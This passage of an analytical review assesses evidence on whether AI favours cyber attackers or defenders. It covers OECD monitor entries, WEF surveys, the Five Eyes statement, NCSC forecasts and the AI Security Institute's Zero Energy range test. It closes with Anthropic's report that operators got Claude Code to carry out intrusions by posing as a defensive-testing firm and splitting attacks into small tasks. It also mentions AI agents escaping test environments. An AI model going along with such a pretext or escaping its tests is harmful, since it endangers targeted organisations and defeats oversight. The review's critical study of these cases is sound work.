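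### From a company's statement to an OECD entry

Two entries from August 2026 show what happens when the original source is a company that sells security products.

The first concerns Corma, a cybersecurity start-up that simulated attacks. According to *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Expose Security Gaps, Prompting New AI Defense Initiatives*, AI attackers breached defences in 88% of tests, while AI defence systems detected only 12% of threats. These figures add up to 100%, so they may describe a single result, in which the defences caught 12 of every 100 attacks and the other 88 got through.

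The entry omits almost everything a reader would need to judge that result. It does not give the number of tests, so the percentage could represent 22 successes in 25 attempts or 8,800 in 10,000. It also does not identify the AI models on either side, describe the networks, or indicate whether anyone had configured the defences for them. Even a good product would miss most attacks if Corma had set it up badly.

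Corma also had a commercial interest in the outcome. The software-written summary repeats the company's sales claim that it has developed specialised AI defence models and that major enterprises already use them, but omits the design of the test. The summary's title, "AI-Driven Cyberattacks Expose Security Gaps", is also misleading because it reads like a description of real attacks.

The monitor labelled the simulation a hazard, on the grounds that it demonstrated a "credible threat" but had harmed nobody. This is defensible under the OECD's definition, because the attacks could plausibly cause harm if someone carried them out for real. But the software had only press coverage of Corma's claim, and it treated the claim as a demonstration. A careful experiment and an exaggerated press release would get the same label if journalists described them the same way.

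The second entry, *AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Surge as Adversaries Exploit and Target AI Systems*, summarises the 2026 Threat Hunting Report from the security company CrowdStrike. According to the summary, attackers, including state-sponsored groups from China and North Korea, use AI to exploit vulnerabilities quickly, create malicious tools and poison AI frameworks. CrowdStrike investigates real intrusions, so its claims deserve more weight than a start-up's simulation, although it too sells protection against the attackers it describes.

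The monitor labelled this an "incident", but its explanation contradicts itself. It begins with the claim that the attackers' actions "can lead to" harm, which is how the OECD defines a hazard. It ends by classing them as an incident because of "realized harm", without naming a victim, a place or a date. One of the harms it lists, a violation of trust in AI systems, is not in the OECD's definition.

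An annual report may cover hundreds of intrusions, but it produces one entry, the same as a single theft would. One well-documented attack could also become several entries, because the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days and investigators often publish the details of an intrusion weeks or months afterwards. The OECD warns that articles published after the four days are likely to appear as a separate event.

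Neither company did anything improper by publishing its findings, but citing the entry with "according to the OECD" is misleading because the OECD did not endorse the findings. Each company's statement reached the OECD entry through a journalist, a news database and several language models. It lost its details along the way, and nobody checked it.

### What the monitor can still be used for

Some entries have more basic faults. *AI-Driven Cyberattacks and Military Integration Raise Security Concerns in Europe*, from May 2026, combines a Google warning about AI-assisted hacking with unrelated news. Two of its six attached articles cover the warning. The others are one on European armies, one on AI in cinema and two copies of a story about AI assistants in government ministries. The entry lists death among its harms because it includes the article on armies.

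The Google warning concerned a criminal group that had used AI to find a new vulnerability and build an exploit for it. The attack was stopped before it did widespread damage. The monitor classified it as an incident, with realised harm "or very close to it", although under the OECD's definitions an attack that nearly caused harm should be a hazard.

In December 2025 the monitor labelled *AI-Powered Cyberattacks Outpace Traditional Defenses, Escalating Global Security Risks* a hazard, but it gave that label to only two of the entry's five articles. It labelled one an incident and the other two "complementary information", including an article on the Stanford study that the summary opens with. The explanation for the incident label refers to harm of type "(e)", but the OECD's published list stops at (d).

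These examples show that the site's count of cyber incidents does not measure the number of cyberattacks. The count could rise because of more press interest, a change of model or a few misclassified stories. The examples do not establish how often the monitor makes mistakes, which would require comparing a random sample of entries with the articles.

The monitor is much more useful as an index. It covers news in many languages, including the Persian and Chinese articles behind the entries just described, which most policymakers in Europe or North America would never see. A researcher can follow an entry's articles back to the company, court or agency that made the original claim. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé use the monitor in roughly this way when they link to an entry on AI agents that escaped from their testing environments. Researchers can also use it to see which subjects journalists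 were covering at a given time. To compile statistics on attacks, they would have to select by hand only the entries with an identifiable victim and some evidence that the attacker had used AI.

### The World Economic Forum's survey

The World Economic Forum (2026) based the January 2026 edition of its annual *Global Cybersecurity Outlook*, written with the consultancy Accenture, mainly on a survey. The Forum reports that 873 people from 99 countries responded between 25 August and 1 October 2025. After checking their qualifications, it kept the responses of 804 people from 92 countries.

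Two-thirds of the respondents were senior executives. They included 316 chief information security officers (who run their organisations' defences), 105 chief executives and 123 others, such as chief risk officers. The rest came from universities, civil society and the public sector. The Forum also held group interviews with 52 participants and several workshops.

The survey's most quoted result is that 94% of respondents identified AI as the most significant driver of change in cybersecurity. In describing its method, the World Economic Forum does not say that the 804 respondents were a random sample, and it gives no response rate. If the sample were random, the margin of error for that share would be less than two percentage points. The Forum thanks organisations such as the Cloud Security Alliance and the Cyber Threat Alliance for contributing to the survey, so some respondents may have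 come through professional networks that follow the subject closely. The survey also averaged only about nine respondents per country, too few to say much about any one country.

A larger or more representative sample would probably still find that most security leaders think AI matters. The problem is that respondents could name AI as the main driver of change for very different reasons. One might expect it to overwhelm defenders, another might expect it to eliminate most software flaws, and a third might be spending the year writing rules for employees' use of chatbots. The 94% is therefore strong evidence that security leaders are paying attention to AI, but it is no evidence of whether AI favours attackers or defenders.

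The survey also closed before Anthropic disclosed a largely automated intrusion in November 2025 and announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, both of which changed the debate. The Forum repeated the 94% figure in a May 2026 press release, *New Report Shows How AI Gives Cybersecurity Competitive Advantage*, and readers could easily have taken it as a reaction to the new models. The release also changed the wording, calling AI "the defining force" in one line and "a defining force" a few lines later.

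### The Forum's case for defenders

The press release accompanied *Empowering Defenders*, a World Economic Forum paper produced with the consultancy KPMG. *Empowering Defenders* is the only publication in this group that deals mainly with defence, which most of the assessments neglect. It draws on 20 case studies and on interviews and workshops with 105 people from 84 organisations.

The World Economic Forum accepts the usual point that attackers need only one way in, but argues that defenders have internal data that attackers lack. A company can give an AI system its list of machines, its network plans and its records of normal activity, and ask which of the many flaws in its systems would let an intruder reach something valuable. This is a good argument if the company keeps such records up to date, though an attacker who gets inside may be able to steal them.

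The Forum's partner companies submitted the case studies. One of them, Accenture, had more than 100,000 publicly accessible websites, and a person needed about 15 minutes to check each one for common security problems. Checking them all would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than a decade of work for one employee, which was too expensive to do. Accenture built an AI system that takes less than a minute per site. This cut the total to under 1,700 hours and made a full check practical.

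| Company | What it used AI for | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture | Checking its own websites | From 15 minutes to under one minute per site |
| KPMG | Linking attacks to known groups | 25% more "operational efficiency" |
| Rubrik | Reviewing the security of new products | Three times the coverage in half the time |
| Microsoft | Searching documents for clues about attackers | From hours to minutes |
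| IBM | Detecting and investigating threats | Investigations 37% shorter |

All of these figures come from the companies that built or used the systems. Accenture and KPMG also helped the Forum write its two publications, and both sell cybersecurity advice. Partners are unlikely to volunteer a project that failed, so the cases show what is possible when things go well rather than what a typical organisation should expect. KPMG's 25% is particularly hard to interpret because "operational efficiency" could mean many things.

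Most of the gains are also in finding and analysing problems. ENISA and CERT-EU argue that repair is now the slow step, and Accenture's figures do not show how many of the problems on its 100,000 sites were fixed, or how quickly. If the repair team was already busy, a faster search would mostly have produced a longer list of unfixed problems. IBM's shorter investigations are more relevant to the balance between attack and defence, since a defender who understands an intrusion sooner can stop it sooner.

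The Forum's broadest claim is that organisations using AI extensively in security shortened breaches by about 80 days and cut the average cost of a breach by $1.9 million. In the press release, the Forum gave the saving as "up to $1.9 million", which turns an average into a maximum. The larger problem is that the organisations chose whether to use AI. For example, well-funded security teams might end a breach in 200 days and poorly funded ones in 280, with or without AI. If only the well-funded teams bought AI tools, a comparison would show an 80-day benefit even though the tools did nothing. Some of the reported benefit may well be real, but researchers would have to compare organisations with similar budgets and staff to know how much.

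Akshay Joshi, who heads the Forum's cybersecurity centre, said only that AI "has the potential" to shift the balance towards defenders. The Forum also warns that teams may trust automated decisions too much and lose the skill to step in when a system fails. Both statements fit the evidence better than the press release's headline.

### Two very different adoption figures

The Forum reports that 77% of organisations use AI in cybersecurity, apparently based on its 2025 survey. The most common uses were detecting phishing (52%), detecting intrusions and other anomalies (46%) and analysing user behaviour (40%). The OECD reported a figure of 5.3% in October 2026, from official statistics on almost the same subject for 2025.

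| | OECD statistics | World Economic Forum survey |
|---|---|---|
| Who is counted | Enterprises across OECD countries | Organisations of 804 security leaders and others in 92 countries |
| Share using AI for security in 2025 | 5.3% | 77% |
| By size | 26.7% of large, 9.6% of medium-sized and 3.7% of small firms | Higher in larger companies |
| Measures whether AI prevented attacks | No | No |

Most of the gap comes from who is in each group. The vast majority of enterprises are small, so the OECD's average is close to the figure for small firms. Few restaurants have a chief information security officer who could answer the Forum's survey. *As business turns to AI for cybersecurity, individuals expand privacy protection* (Gibson, 2026) reports that, in the OECD's data, 18.1% of firms in information and communication used AI for security, against 2.1% in accommodation and food services.

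But size does not explain the whole difference, since the OECD's figure for large firms is still only 26.7%. Respondents may also have understood the questions differently. A small firm whose email provider filters phishing with machine learning may not know that it uses AI for security, while a security executive might count any product with AI in its description. The true share of organisations with some AI-based protection could therefore be well above 5.3%, though it is very unlikely to be near 77% for businesses in general.

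Adoption is growing quickly from this low base. The OECD's figure rose by 23.2% in a year. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *Large businesses are far more likely to use AI for cybersecurity* that this is a relative increase. The share of enterprises rose by one percentage point, from about 4.3% to 5.3%.

Neither figure shows whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, because organisations that use AI for security are not necessarily safer, and neither the OECD nor the Forum counted how many attackers had adopted it. The first *International AI Safety Report* expected attackers to gain under certain conditions, one of which was that some defenders would lack the best AI. The OECD's breakdown by size is relevant to that condition, since large firms were seven times as likely as small ones to use AI for security in 2025. Unless cloud and software providers protect small firms without their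 noticing, the balance may be shifting towards defenders at a bank and towards attackers at the small supplier whose systems connect to it.

In the same OECD release, Gibson reports that 17.7% of enterprises had a security incident in 2023, 28.2% more than in 2018. Chatbots able to write convincing emails or useful code became widely available only towards the end of that period, so AI can hardly account for most of the increase.

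### The United Nations and financial regulators

The UN helps advise on the *International AI Safety Report*, but its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is separate. The General Assembly set up the panel in August 2025 with 40 members who serve as individuals, not as government delegates. Researchers at UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, also publish under their own names and do not speak for member states. A conclusion from either group would be expert advice that governments had not agreed to, unlike a UN resolution.

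Financial regulators worry about cyberattacks because many banks depend on the same software and payment systems, so one flaw could affect much of the industry at once. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system for the G20, has expressed concerns about frontier AI similar to those of the Five Eyes. This is a warning from the chair, not an assessment that the board's members have reviewed. Martin also reports that software makers issued patches at record rates between the Five Eyes warning in June and late September 2026, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks by then.

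## The Five Eyes statement and national assessments

On 22 June 2026 the heads of six Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies published a joint warning about AI for company boards and senior executives. The agencies have access to intelligence that the *International AI Safety Report*, the OECD and the World Economic Forum cannot draw on, but the warning discloses none of it. National bodies, most of them British, have published much more specific judgements and test results.

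### The joint statement of June 2026

*The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) is a three-page statement by the Five Eyes cyber security agencies. Its signatories head the cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the cybersecurity directorate of the US National Security Agency. All of these bodies except CISA are part of their countries' signals intelligence agencies.

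The agency heads write that AI lowers the barriers for malicious actors, makes attacks faster and more complex, and shortens the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it. They expect frontier models to exceed "current industry expectations" and transform both attack and defence within months rather than years.

This forecast is hard to check because the signatories do not define the transformation, and "months" could mean three or twenty. The word is still useful to a company that reviews its security once a year, since it implies that a review may be out of date before the next one.

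The signatories write that AI will improve defence "over time", but they describe its help to attackers in the present tense. The statement does not say outright that attackers will gain more than defenders, but this wording implies a temporary advantage for attackers, as CERT-EU had argued in April and the *International AI Safety Report* had suggested in January 2025.

The signatories ask organisations to take five practical steps:

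- disconnect systems that do not need to be reachable from outside
- install patches faster
- deal with old systems that their makers no longer support
- limit who can access critical systems, and check their identity properly
- rehearse the response to an attack, on the assumption that one will succeed

The Five Eyes statement acknowledges that none of its advice is new. Each step would also reduce the damage from attackers who never use AI, so a board can follow the advice without believing the forecast. The advice on patching is the most closely tied to AI, but it sets no target, so a company that cut its patching time from 60 days to 50 could claim to have followed it.

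The Five Eyes cyber security agencies also want defenders to use AI to find flaws earlier, improve software, watch for unusual behaviour and respond faster. They say this reduces the cost and impact of incidents, but cite no source. The World Economic Forum based a similar claim on a comparison that could not separate the effect of AI from the effect of larger security budgets.

The statement cites no incident, test result or statistic, and names no AI model or hostile country. The six officials behind it may have relied on secret reports of AI-assisted attacks, published tests or what AI companies had told them. Readers cannot tell which, so the statement is evidence that well-informed officials were worried, but it adds no evidence that anyone else can examine.

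The number of signatures should not carry much weight either. The signatories call their partnership "deep and transparent" and stress how much threat information they share. Sharing helps each agency notice attacks it would have missed alone, but it also means one mistaken report could mislead all six.

Two days later the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) repeated the call, urging organisations in Canada to act before an incident could grow into "a major operational and financial crisis". Its head had signed the Five Eyes statement, so this was a national follow-up rather than an independent assessment.

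### Reactions and early results

Press reports made the forecast sound firmer than it was. The signatories wrote that frontier AI models "are anticipated" to transform attackers' and defenders' capabilities within months, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* opens with a warning that frontier AI "will" do so.

Martin was more sceptical three months later, writing that the nature of the "fundamental transformation" remained unclear. He also noted that attacks had not risen to match the record number of patches.

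Record patching without a matching rise in reported attacks has at least two possible explanations. Defenders may have used AI to find and fix flaws before attackers could exploit them, or attackers may have begun to exploit the flaws in ways that victims had not yet noticed or reported. The second explanation becomes less likely with each month that passes without a rise, but espionage can go undetected for years.

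Later evidence better supports the claim that models would exceed expectations. Henry de Zoete, who runs the UK's AI Security Institute, wrote in December that the institute had expected its hardest test to last "a lot longer" than it did. The evidence so far suggests that the signatories were right about AI's capabilities, but it has not shown that attackers have made much use of AI.

### The UK's forecasts to 2028

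The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Its assessment staff make forecasts in words such as "likely", which the UK government defines as fixed ranges of probability. NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, an assessment from autumn 2026, examines current trends in the use of AI and projects them to 2028. The staff draw on industry knowledge, academic work and open sources, which cover every type of evidence that the international reports use, and add classified intelligence.

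The NCSC also made forecasts for the period to 2028 in its annual review, published on 3 November. Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026) reports several of them, and the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the review, summarises the agency's general view. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* adds a forecast about old technology, from a lecture by the NCSC's chief executive at a London defence think tank.

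| What the NCSC expects | Its probability word | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| AI increases the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups | "Highly likely" | Records of how long attacks take and how many people they need |
| Attackers use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028 | "Highly likely" | One well-documented case |
| China, Russia and other states routinely use AI in cyber operations for geopolitical ends by 2028 | "Highly likely" | Mostly secret intelligence and AI companies' records |
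| Attackers use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028 | "Likely" | Incident data that record the use of AI |
| AI fundamentally changes what attackers want | "Unlikely" to happen | New kinds of target or demand |

The ransomware forecast received the most attention, but a single attack on a water company with largely AI-generated ransomware would fulfil it, even if ordinary ransomware would have done the same damage. The criminal group FunkSec was already using software that AI had largely generated. The forecast about old technology matters to many more organisations because it concerns attacks at scale, but the NCSC is less confident about it.

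Newspapers also had to interpret "by 2028", which could mean before the year starts or before it ends. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) put the deadline close to the later date, and its headline described a high probability as something the country "must expect".

Unlike the cyber section of the *International AI Safety Report*, the review names countries. Constantin reports that the NCSC considers China the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure, and thinks it highly likely that China intends to do so. The NCSC called Russia the "most audacious" cyber threat. Its case study was the attempt on Poland's energy grid in December 2025, which could have cut off power to 500,000 people. The UK and EU attributed the attack to a unit of Russia's FSB security service. Constantin mentions no role for AI in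 it, so the case shows a capable state's intent but not that AI would have made the attempt succeed.

The review's record of past attacks is less dramatic than its forecasts. In the year to 31 August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant. Most successful attacks used familiar methods. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began with an attack on an internet-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or an attack on a remote access service.

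Like ENISA's categories, these four do not record whether attackers used AI. Attackers could have been using AI widely for ordinary methods, but nothing in the record suggests that they had mostly moved on to new ones.

In an earlier, more general assessment looking ahead to 2027, the NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" continue to make elements of intrusions more effective and efficient, increasing their frequency and intensity. The forecasts to 2028 are more useful because they name targets, countries and types of attack, but only an agency that records attackers' use of AI could confirm most of them.

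### An official's argument that AI favours attackers

The NCSC's clearest public statement on the offence-defence balance came in September 2026, when Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, wrote that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". Martin reports Chismon's argument in detail.

Chismon started from the signals that tell an automated system whether it has succeeded. An exploit either works or doesn't, and malware either contacts its operator or doesn't, so an AI agent can try something, see the result and try again. Defenders often have no such signal, because a quiet network may be secure or may contain an unnoticed intruder.

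He then compared the consequences of mistakes for attackers and defenders. An attacker may lose almost nothing when an attack fails, whereas defenders work on live systems that their organisations need. A patch might disable the remote access that staff use, and a new firewall rule might block a payment system. Because a bad decision can do as much damage as an attack, someone has to approve each action and answer for it. AI can propose actions faster than that person can approve them.

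This argument is strongest for defending a network in use and weaker for finding flaws before software is released. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a crash proved that a flaw was real, and developers can test a patched program before any customer installs it. Attackers can also lack a clear signal, because an intruder who needs to stay hidden for months cannot easily tell whether a defender has noticed and is watching.

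Chismon's view conflicts with ENISA's suggestion, made two months earlier, that operators of critical services use autonomous patching. ENISA was more worried about delay, and Chismon about faulty automatic changes. The NCSC's framework for automation offers a way to choose between them, based on how far an action reaches, its impact, how critical the affected system is, and how predictable and reversible the result would be. Cutting one suspicious laptop off the network affects one person and takes a minute to undo. Automatically changing a hospital's remote access system could lock out every doctor who works from another site.

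Chismon advised organisations to start using AI in defence for low-risk tasks, such as summarising intelligence for human analysts, and to keep improving their security in conventional ways. The NCSC is building Cyber Shield, a system of AI agents meant to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. But Chismon acknowledged that nobody had yet worked out how to make autonomous defensive actions safe.

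Chismon's post is more cautious than the Five Eyes statement, in which his own chief executive urged defenders to match attackers' use of AI. He was writing about what defenders can rely on now, whereas the AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, a joint project with the NCSC, concerns how AI might eventually bring "game-changing improvements".

### The Zero Energy test

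The AI Security Institute tests frontier models for the UK government. On 1 December 2026 it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, with results from its hardest cyber range so far. Two OpenAI models completed the attack without human help in every run that finished.

Zero Energy simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The network follows many recommended practices and, unlike the institute's earlier ranges, has no deliberately planted weak route, so the models had to find a way through that the designers had not intended.

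| Model | Runs completed successfully | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11, after an unrelated fault stopped a twelfth | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None | None |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Most headlines used this time, although the median run by the same model took almost three times as long. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) corrects another misleading comparison, the claim that the model did in five hours what had taken people five months. The institute needed those five months to design, build and secure the range, so they do not measure how long a human attacker would take.

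The models also surprised the institute with their methods. They formed hypotheses about the network, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes the institute as calling this "original and experimental security research", which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. Closing known weaknesses can stop a model that only repeats known techniques, but it is less reliable against one that investigates a network and finds new weaknesses.

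The AI Security Institute's earlier range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes a network of about 20 machines in four sections, and the institute estimated that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. In the same evaluation, the institute found that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

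GPT-5.6 Sol did better on The Last Ones than any other model in The Decoder's comparison, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, but it never completed Zero Energy. That suggests the new range is much harder, although the institute thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. The institute cannot quantify the difference in difficulty.

In the test, Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team to watch for the models, isolate the machines they reached or reset the passwords they stole. The test therefore doesn't show whether a model could stay unnoticed, keep its access or do serious damage in a network with a security team.

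A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold, so the test is better evidence about moving through a network than about breaking into one from outside. The next version will test the two starting points separately.

The lack of internet access made the task harder because the models could not download tools or look up documentation. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users, which could have made the task harder or easier, since there were fewer ways in but also less to search. Thesis9 reports that the institute calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" on the models' abilities.

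The institute had also switched off the safeguards that OpenAI uses to stop its public models from helping attackers. This was appropriate for measuring what the models can do, particularly if criminals get around the safeguards or similar models become public, but it means the result does not measure what an ordinary customer could do with GPT-6.2 Astra.

Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence that the model is reliable on this particular network. If its true success rate were below about 78%, it would succeed 12 times in a row less than 5% of the time. But every run used the same network, so the results do not show how many other networks the model could defeat. One attempt on each of 12 different networks would have been more informative about that.

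Experience with real systems fills part of this gap. Martin reports that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. In Zero Energy, the best models could handle a network without obvious mistakes, which the summer incidents showed are common in real networks.

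### The NCSC's response in December

On the day the institute published its results, the NCSC issued *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, by Peter Haigh. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* describes it in detail.

The NCSC describes the result as "a significant step up in cyber capability" but warns that it does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. The NCSC thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that "a proportion" of British companies have networks weak enough for the newest models to break into. The organisations most at risk are those that do not meet Cyber Essentials, a basic government-backed standard, or the more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. The NCSC adds that defenders could probably detect such attacks.

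This judgement is more immediate than the November forecasts but vaguer. "A proportion" could be 2% of networks or 40%, and "possible – perhaps likely" covers a wide range of probabilities. The vagueness is understandable in a post written soon after a single test. Organisations cannot use the judgement to estimate their own risk, but they can use the two named standards to check whether they are in the more exposed group.

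In November the NCSC mainly forecast what attackers would do by 2028. Four weeks later, in December, it described what existing models could already do. The forecast in its chief executive's lecture concerned known flaws in old technology, but Zero Energy was a recently built network that followed good practice, and the models found their own way through it. The NCSC now considers any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date.

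The NCSC's advice also became more demanding. The Five Eyes statement had asked only for faster patching, but the NCSC asks organisations to patch internet-facing systems "within hours (rather than days)". If an organisation cannot scan, patch or monitor one of these systems, the NCSC tells it to replace or remove the system, and to assume in the meantime that an attacker may already be inside. It also suggests putting many other systems behind a corporate login, so that attackers cannot reach them directly.

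Patching within hours leaves less time to test for the botched defensive changes Chismon warned about. The NCSC's first priority reduces this conflict, because an organisation that takes half of its systems off the public internet has half as many urgent patches to test.

In the post, the NCSC was reacting to a test in mid-November, after its annual review came out, and not to a rise in AI-assisted intrusions. The evidence about real attackers had not changed, so the post does not contradict the review's finding that most successful attacks used familiar methods.

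The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach comparable cyber capability during 2027, because the AI Security Institute has found that they trail the frontier by four to six months. GPT-6.2 Astra was released in mid-November 2026, so an equivalent open-weight model would arrive between mid-March and mid-May 2027 if that gap holds.

Open-weight models may take longer to catch up with closed models on complete attacks than on short tasks. The Decoder reports that on 70 separate cyber tasks, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models from four to five months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months at the start of 2025. The gap was wider on The Last Ones, which simulates a complete attack. Even if the gap were twice the NCSC's upper figure, an open-weight equivalent would still arrive in November 2027, so the forecast does not depend much on the exact gap.

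ENISA expected open-weight models to match Mythos Preview within 9 to 12 months. The British estimate of a four-to-six-month gap, counted from April 2026, would have had them catching up between August and October. The British estimate has the advantage of being based on tests of several models, while ENISA did not say who made its forecast. No published comparison on the same cyber range shows which was right.

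### The US National Academies' consultation

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* in 2026 as a rapid expert consultation. Specialists write these consultations from existing evidence when officials need an answer sooner than a full study could provide, and this one contains no new test results or incident data. The Academies review the text before release, but the views are the writers' own, and the format excludes policy recommendations.

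The consultation gave two reasons for the common view that AI favours attackers. One of them, the difficulty of coordinating defenders, is close to Chismon's argument, though he emphasised the need for a responsible person to approve each change, while the consultation emphasised the number of people who have to act together. A bank patching its payment system has both problems, because the security team, the system's owner and the software supplier must all agree before anyone installs the patch.

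The consultation found no widely accepted method for measuring AI's cyber capabilities. The balance between attack and defence is even harder to measure because it also requires comparable measurements of defenders. In Zero Energy, the institute could measure attackers' progress in hours, dollars and successful runs, but there was no defending team to compare them with. A fuller experiment would run the same attack against several defending teams, some with AI tools and some without, and record how often each team noticed and stopped it.

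### How the national and international reports compare

National bodies have much better access to secret and unreleased material than international ones, and they publish faster. They are also somewhat more willing to say whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

| | Access to secret or unreleased material | Time taken | Who gains more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes cyber security agencies, June statement | Intelligence, but none disclosed | Not stated | Attackers now and defenders "over time", by implication |
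| NCSC, annual review | Classified intelligence | Nine weeks after the reporting year ended | Forecasts about attackers, without a comparison |
| Chismon of the NCSC | Access through his agency, but an argument that does not depend on it | Not stated | Attackers |
| AI Security Institute, Zero Energy | A model before its release | 18 days after testing GPT-6.2 Astra | Not tested |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2026 | Mainly published evidence | Two months after the evidence cut-off and a year after planning began | Uncertain |
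| ENISA, July note | Comments from national authorities and private conversations with industry | Nine weeks after the first internal draft | Not assessed |
| CERT-EU, April post | Its own incident work and experiments | Same month as Mythos Preview | Attackers for now |

The AI Security Institute benefited most from early access. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before the public could use the model, and published a technical report with its results. The report is unusually valuable because it lets outsiders examine the method of a test they could not have run. The NCSC's forecasts draw on a wider range of evidence, but nobody outside government can check how much of it supports each probability.

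Publishing quickly also limits how much evidence a report can cover. The institute could publish within 18 days partly because it was reporting one test on one network. Bengio's team had to compare hundreds of studies and respond to reviewers from many countries and companies. Its 2026 edition was slower and more balanced, but was out of date on autonomous attacks within five months. A reader who had to decide in December 2026 whether to patch in hours or days would have learned more from the British publications.

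Whether a publication says clearly if AI favours attackers or defenders seems to depend more on how many people must accept the text than on whether the body behind it is national. CERT-EU, which serves EU institutions, wrote that attackers had the easier task, and Chismon wrote the same five months later. Both publications came from people who could state an argument under their own name or that of a small team. The June statement, which needed the agreement of six agencies, only implied which side AI favours. The *International AI Safety Report* involved many more reviewers and countries and did not favour either answer. These are too few cases to establish a rule.

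### One set of British tests behind several reports

The same British institutions also supply much of the international work. The AI Security Institute houses the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*, and the plan on the Council of the EU's website relies on British tests for its account of how quickly AI is improving. An NCSC warning about a coming "patch wave" became an entry in the OECD's incidents monitor, *UK NCSC Warns of AI-Driven Surge in Software Vulnerability Exploitation* (2026). Software wrote the entry by summarising an article about the British warning, so it is not independent international evidence of a hazard.

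The two British bodies are not independent of each other either. The NCSC reviewed the design of Zero Energy, then used the result as the main evidence for its December post. It also relied on the institute's measurements for its forecast about open-weight models. If next year's international reports cite the institute, the NCSC and news coverage of both, they will be citing the same 23 successful runs several times.

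These connections do not make the results less accurate. The NCSC knows how real companies are attacked, so its involvement probably made the range more realistic. But agreement between the NCSC and the institute cannot show whether the range was representative, because any mistake in its design would affect both their conclusions.

OpenAI's own assessment is a partial check. The company had placed GPT-6.2 Astra in "Critical", the highest category of its cyber risk scale, and the institute says its results support that rating. The July break-in at Hugging Face is more independent evidence, because OpenAI's agents attacked a real company's systems, which no British official had designed. The institute also plans to run Zero Energy on other developers' models, which would show whether the ability is common to several companies' models. To find out whether the result depends on how the institute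 designs its ranges, a laboratory in another country would have to build its own hardened network and run the same models against it, preferably with a security team on duty.

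## Company claims and how the international reports use them

The companies that build frontier models have evidence that nobody else has, including the requests attackers type into their services and the behaviour of unreleased models. Evidence published elsewhere often comes from them. TechInformed quotes the telecoms company Verizon, whose 2025 study of data breaches describes attackers' use of generative AI "as reported by the AI platforms themselves". In the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues cite four sources for state-linked hackers' use of AI, all marked with an asterisk as company work.

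These companies also have a stake in what people believe. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), they had to convince investors that their businesses were sound and governments that their models were not too dangerous. An alarming claim about hacking can advertise a powerful model or invite regulation, so a company may have reason to overstate the danger or to understate it.

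### The espionage campaign of November 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reported that a group had used Claude Code, the company's AI tool for programmers, to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful break-ins and had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

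Human operators chose the targets and built software that divided each attack into small tasks for Claude. They told Claude that it was helping a legitimate security firm with defensive testing. Claude then mapped networks, looked for flaws, collected passwords and sorted stolen data. The operators approved the main steps, such as the move from scouting to attack. Anthropic estimated that they made perhaps four to six of these decisions per campaign.

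Anthropic estimated from the speed, volume and pattern of the requests that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, but it did not define a unit of work. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, so the person accounted for 1–14% of the time. Anthropic put the human share of the whole campaign at 10–20%, so either other stages needed more human time or it was counting something other than hours.

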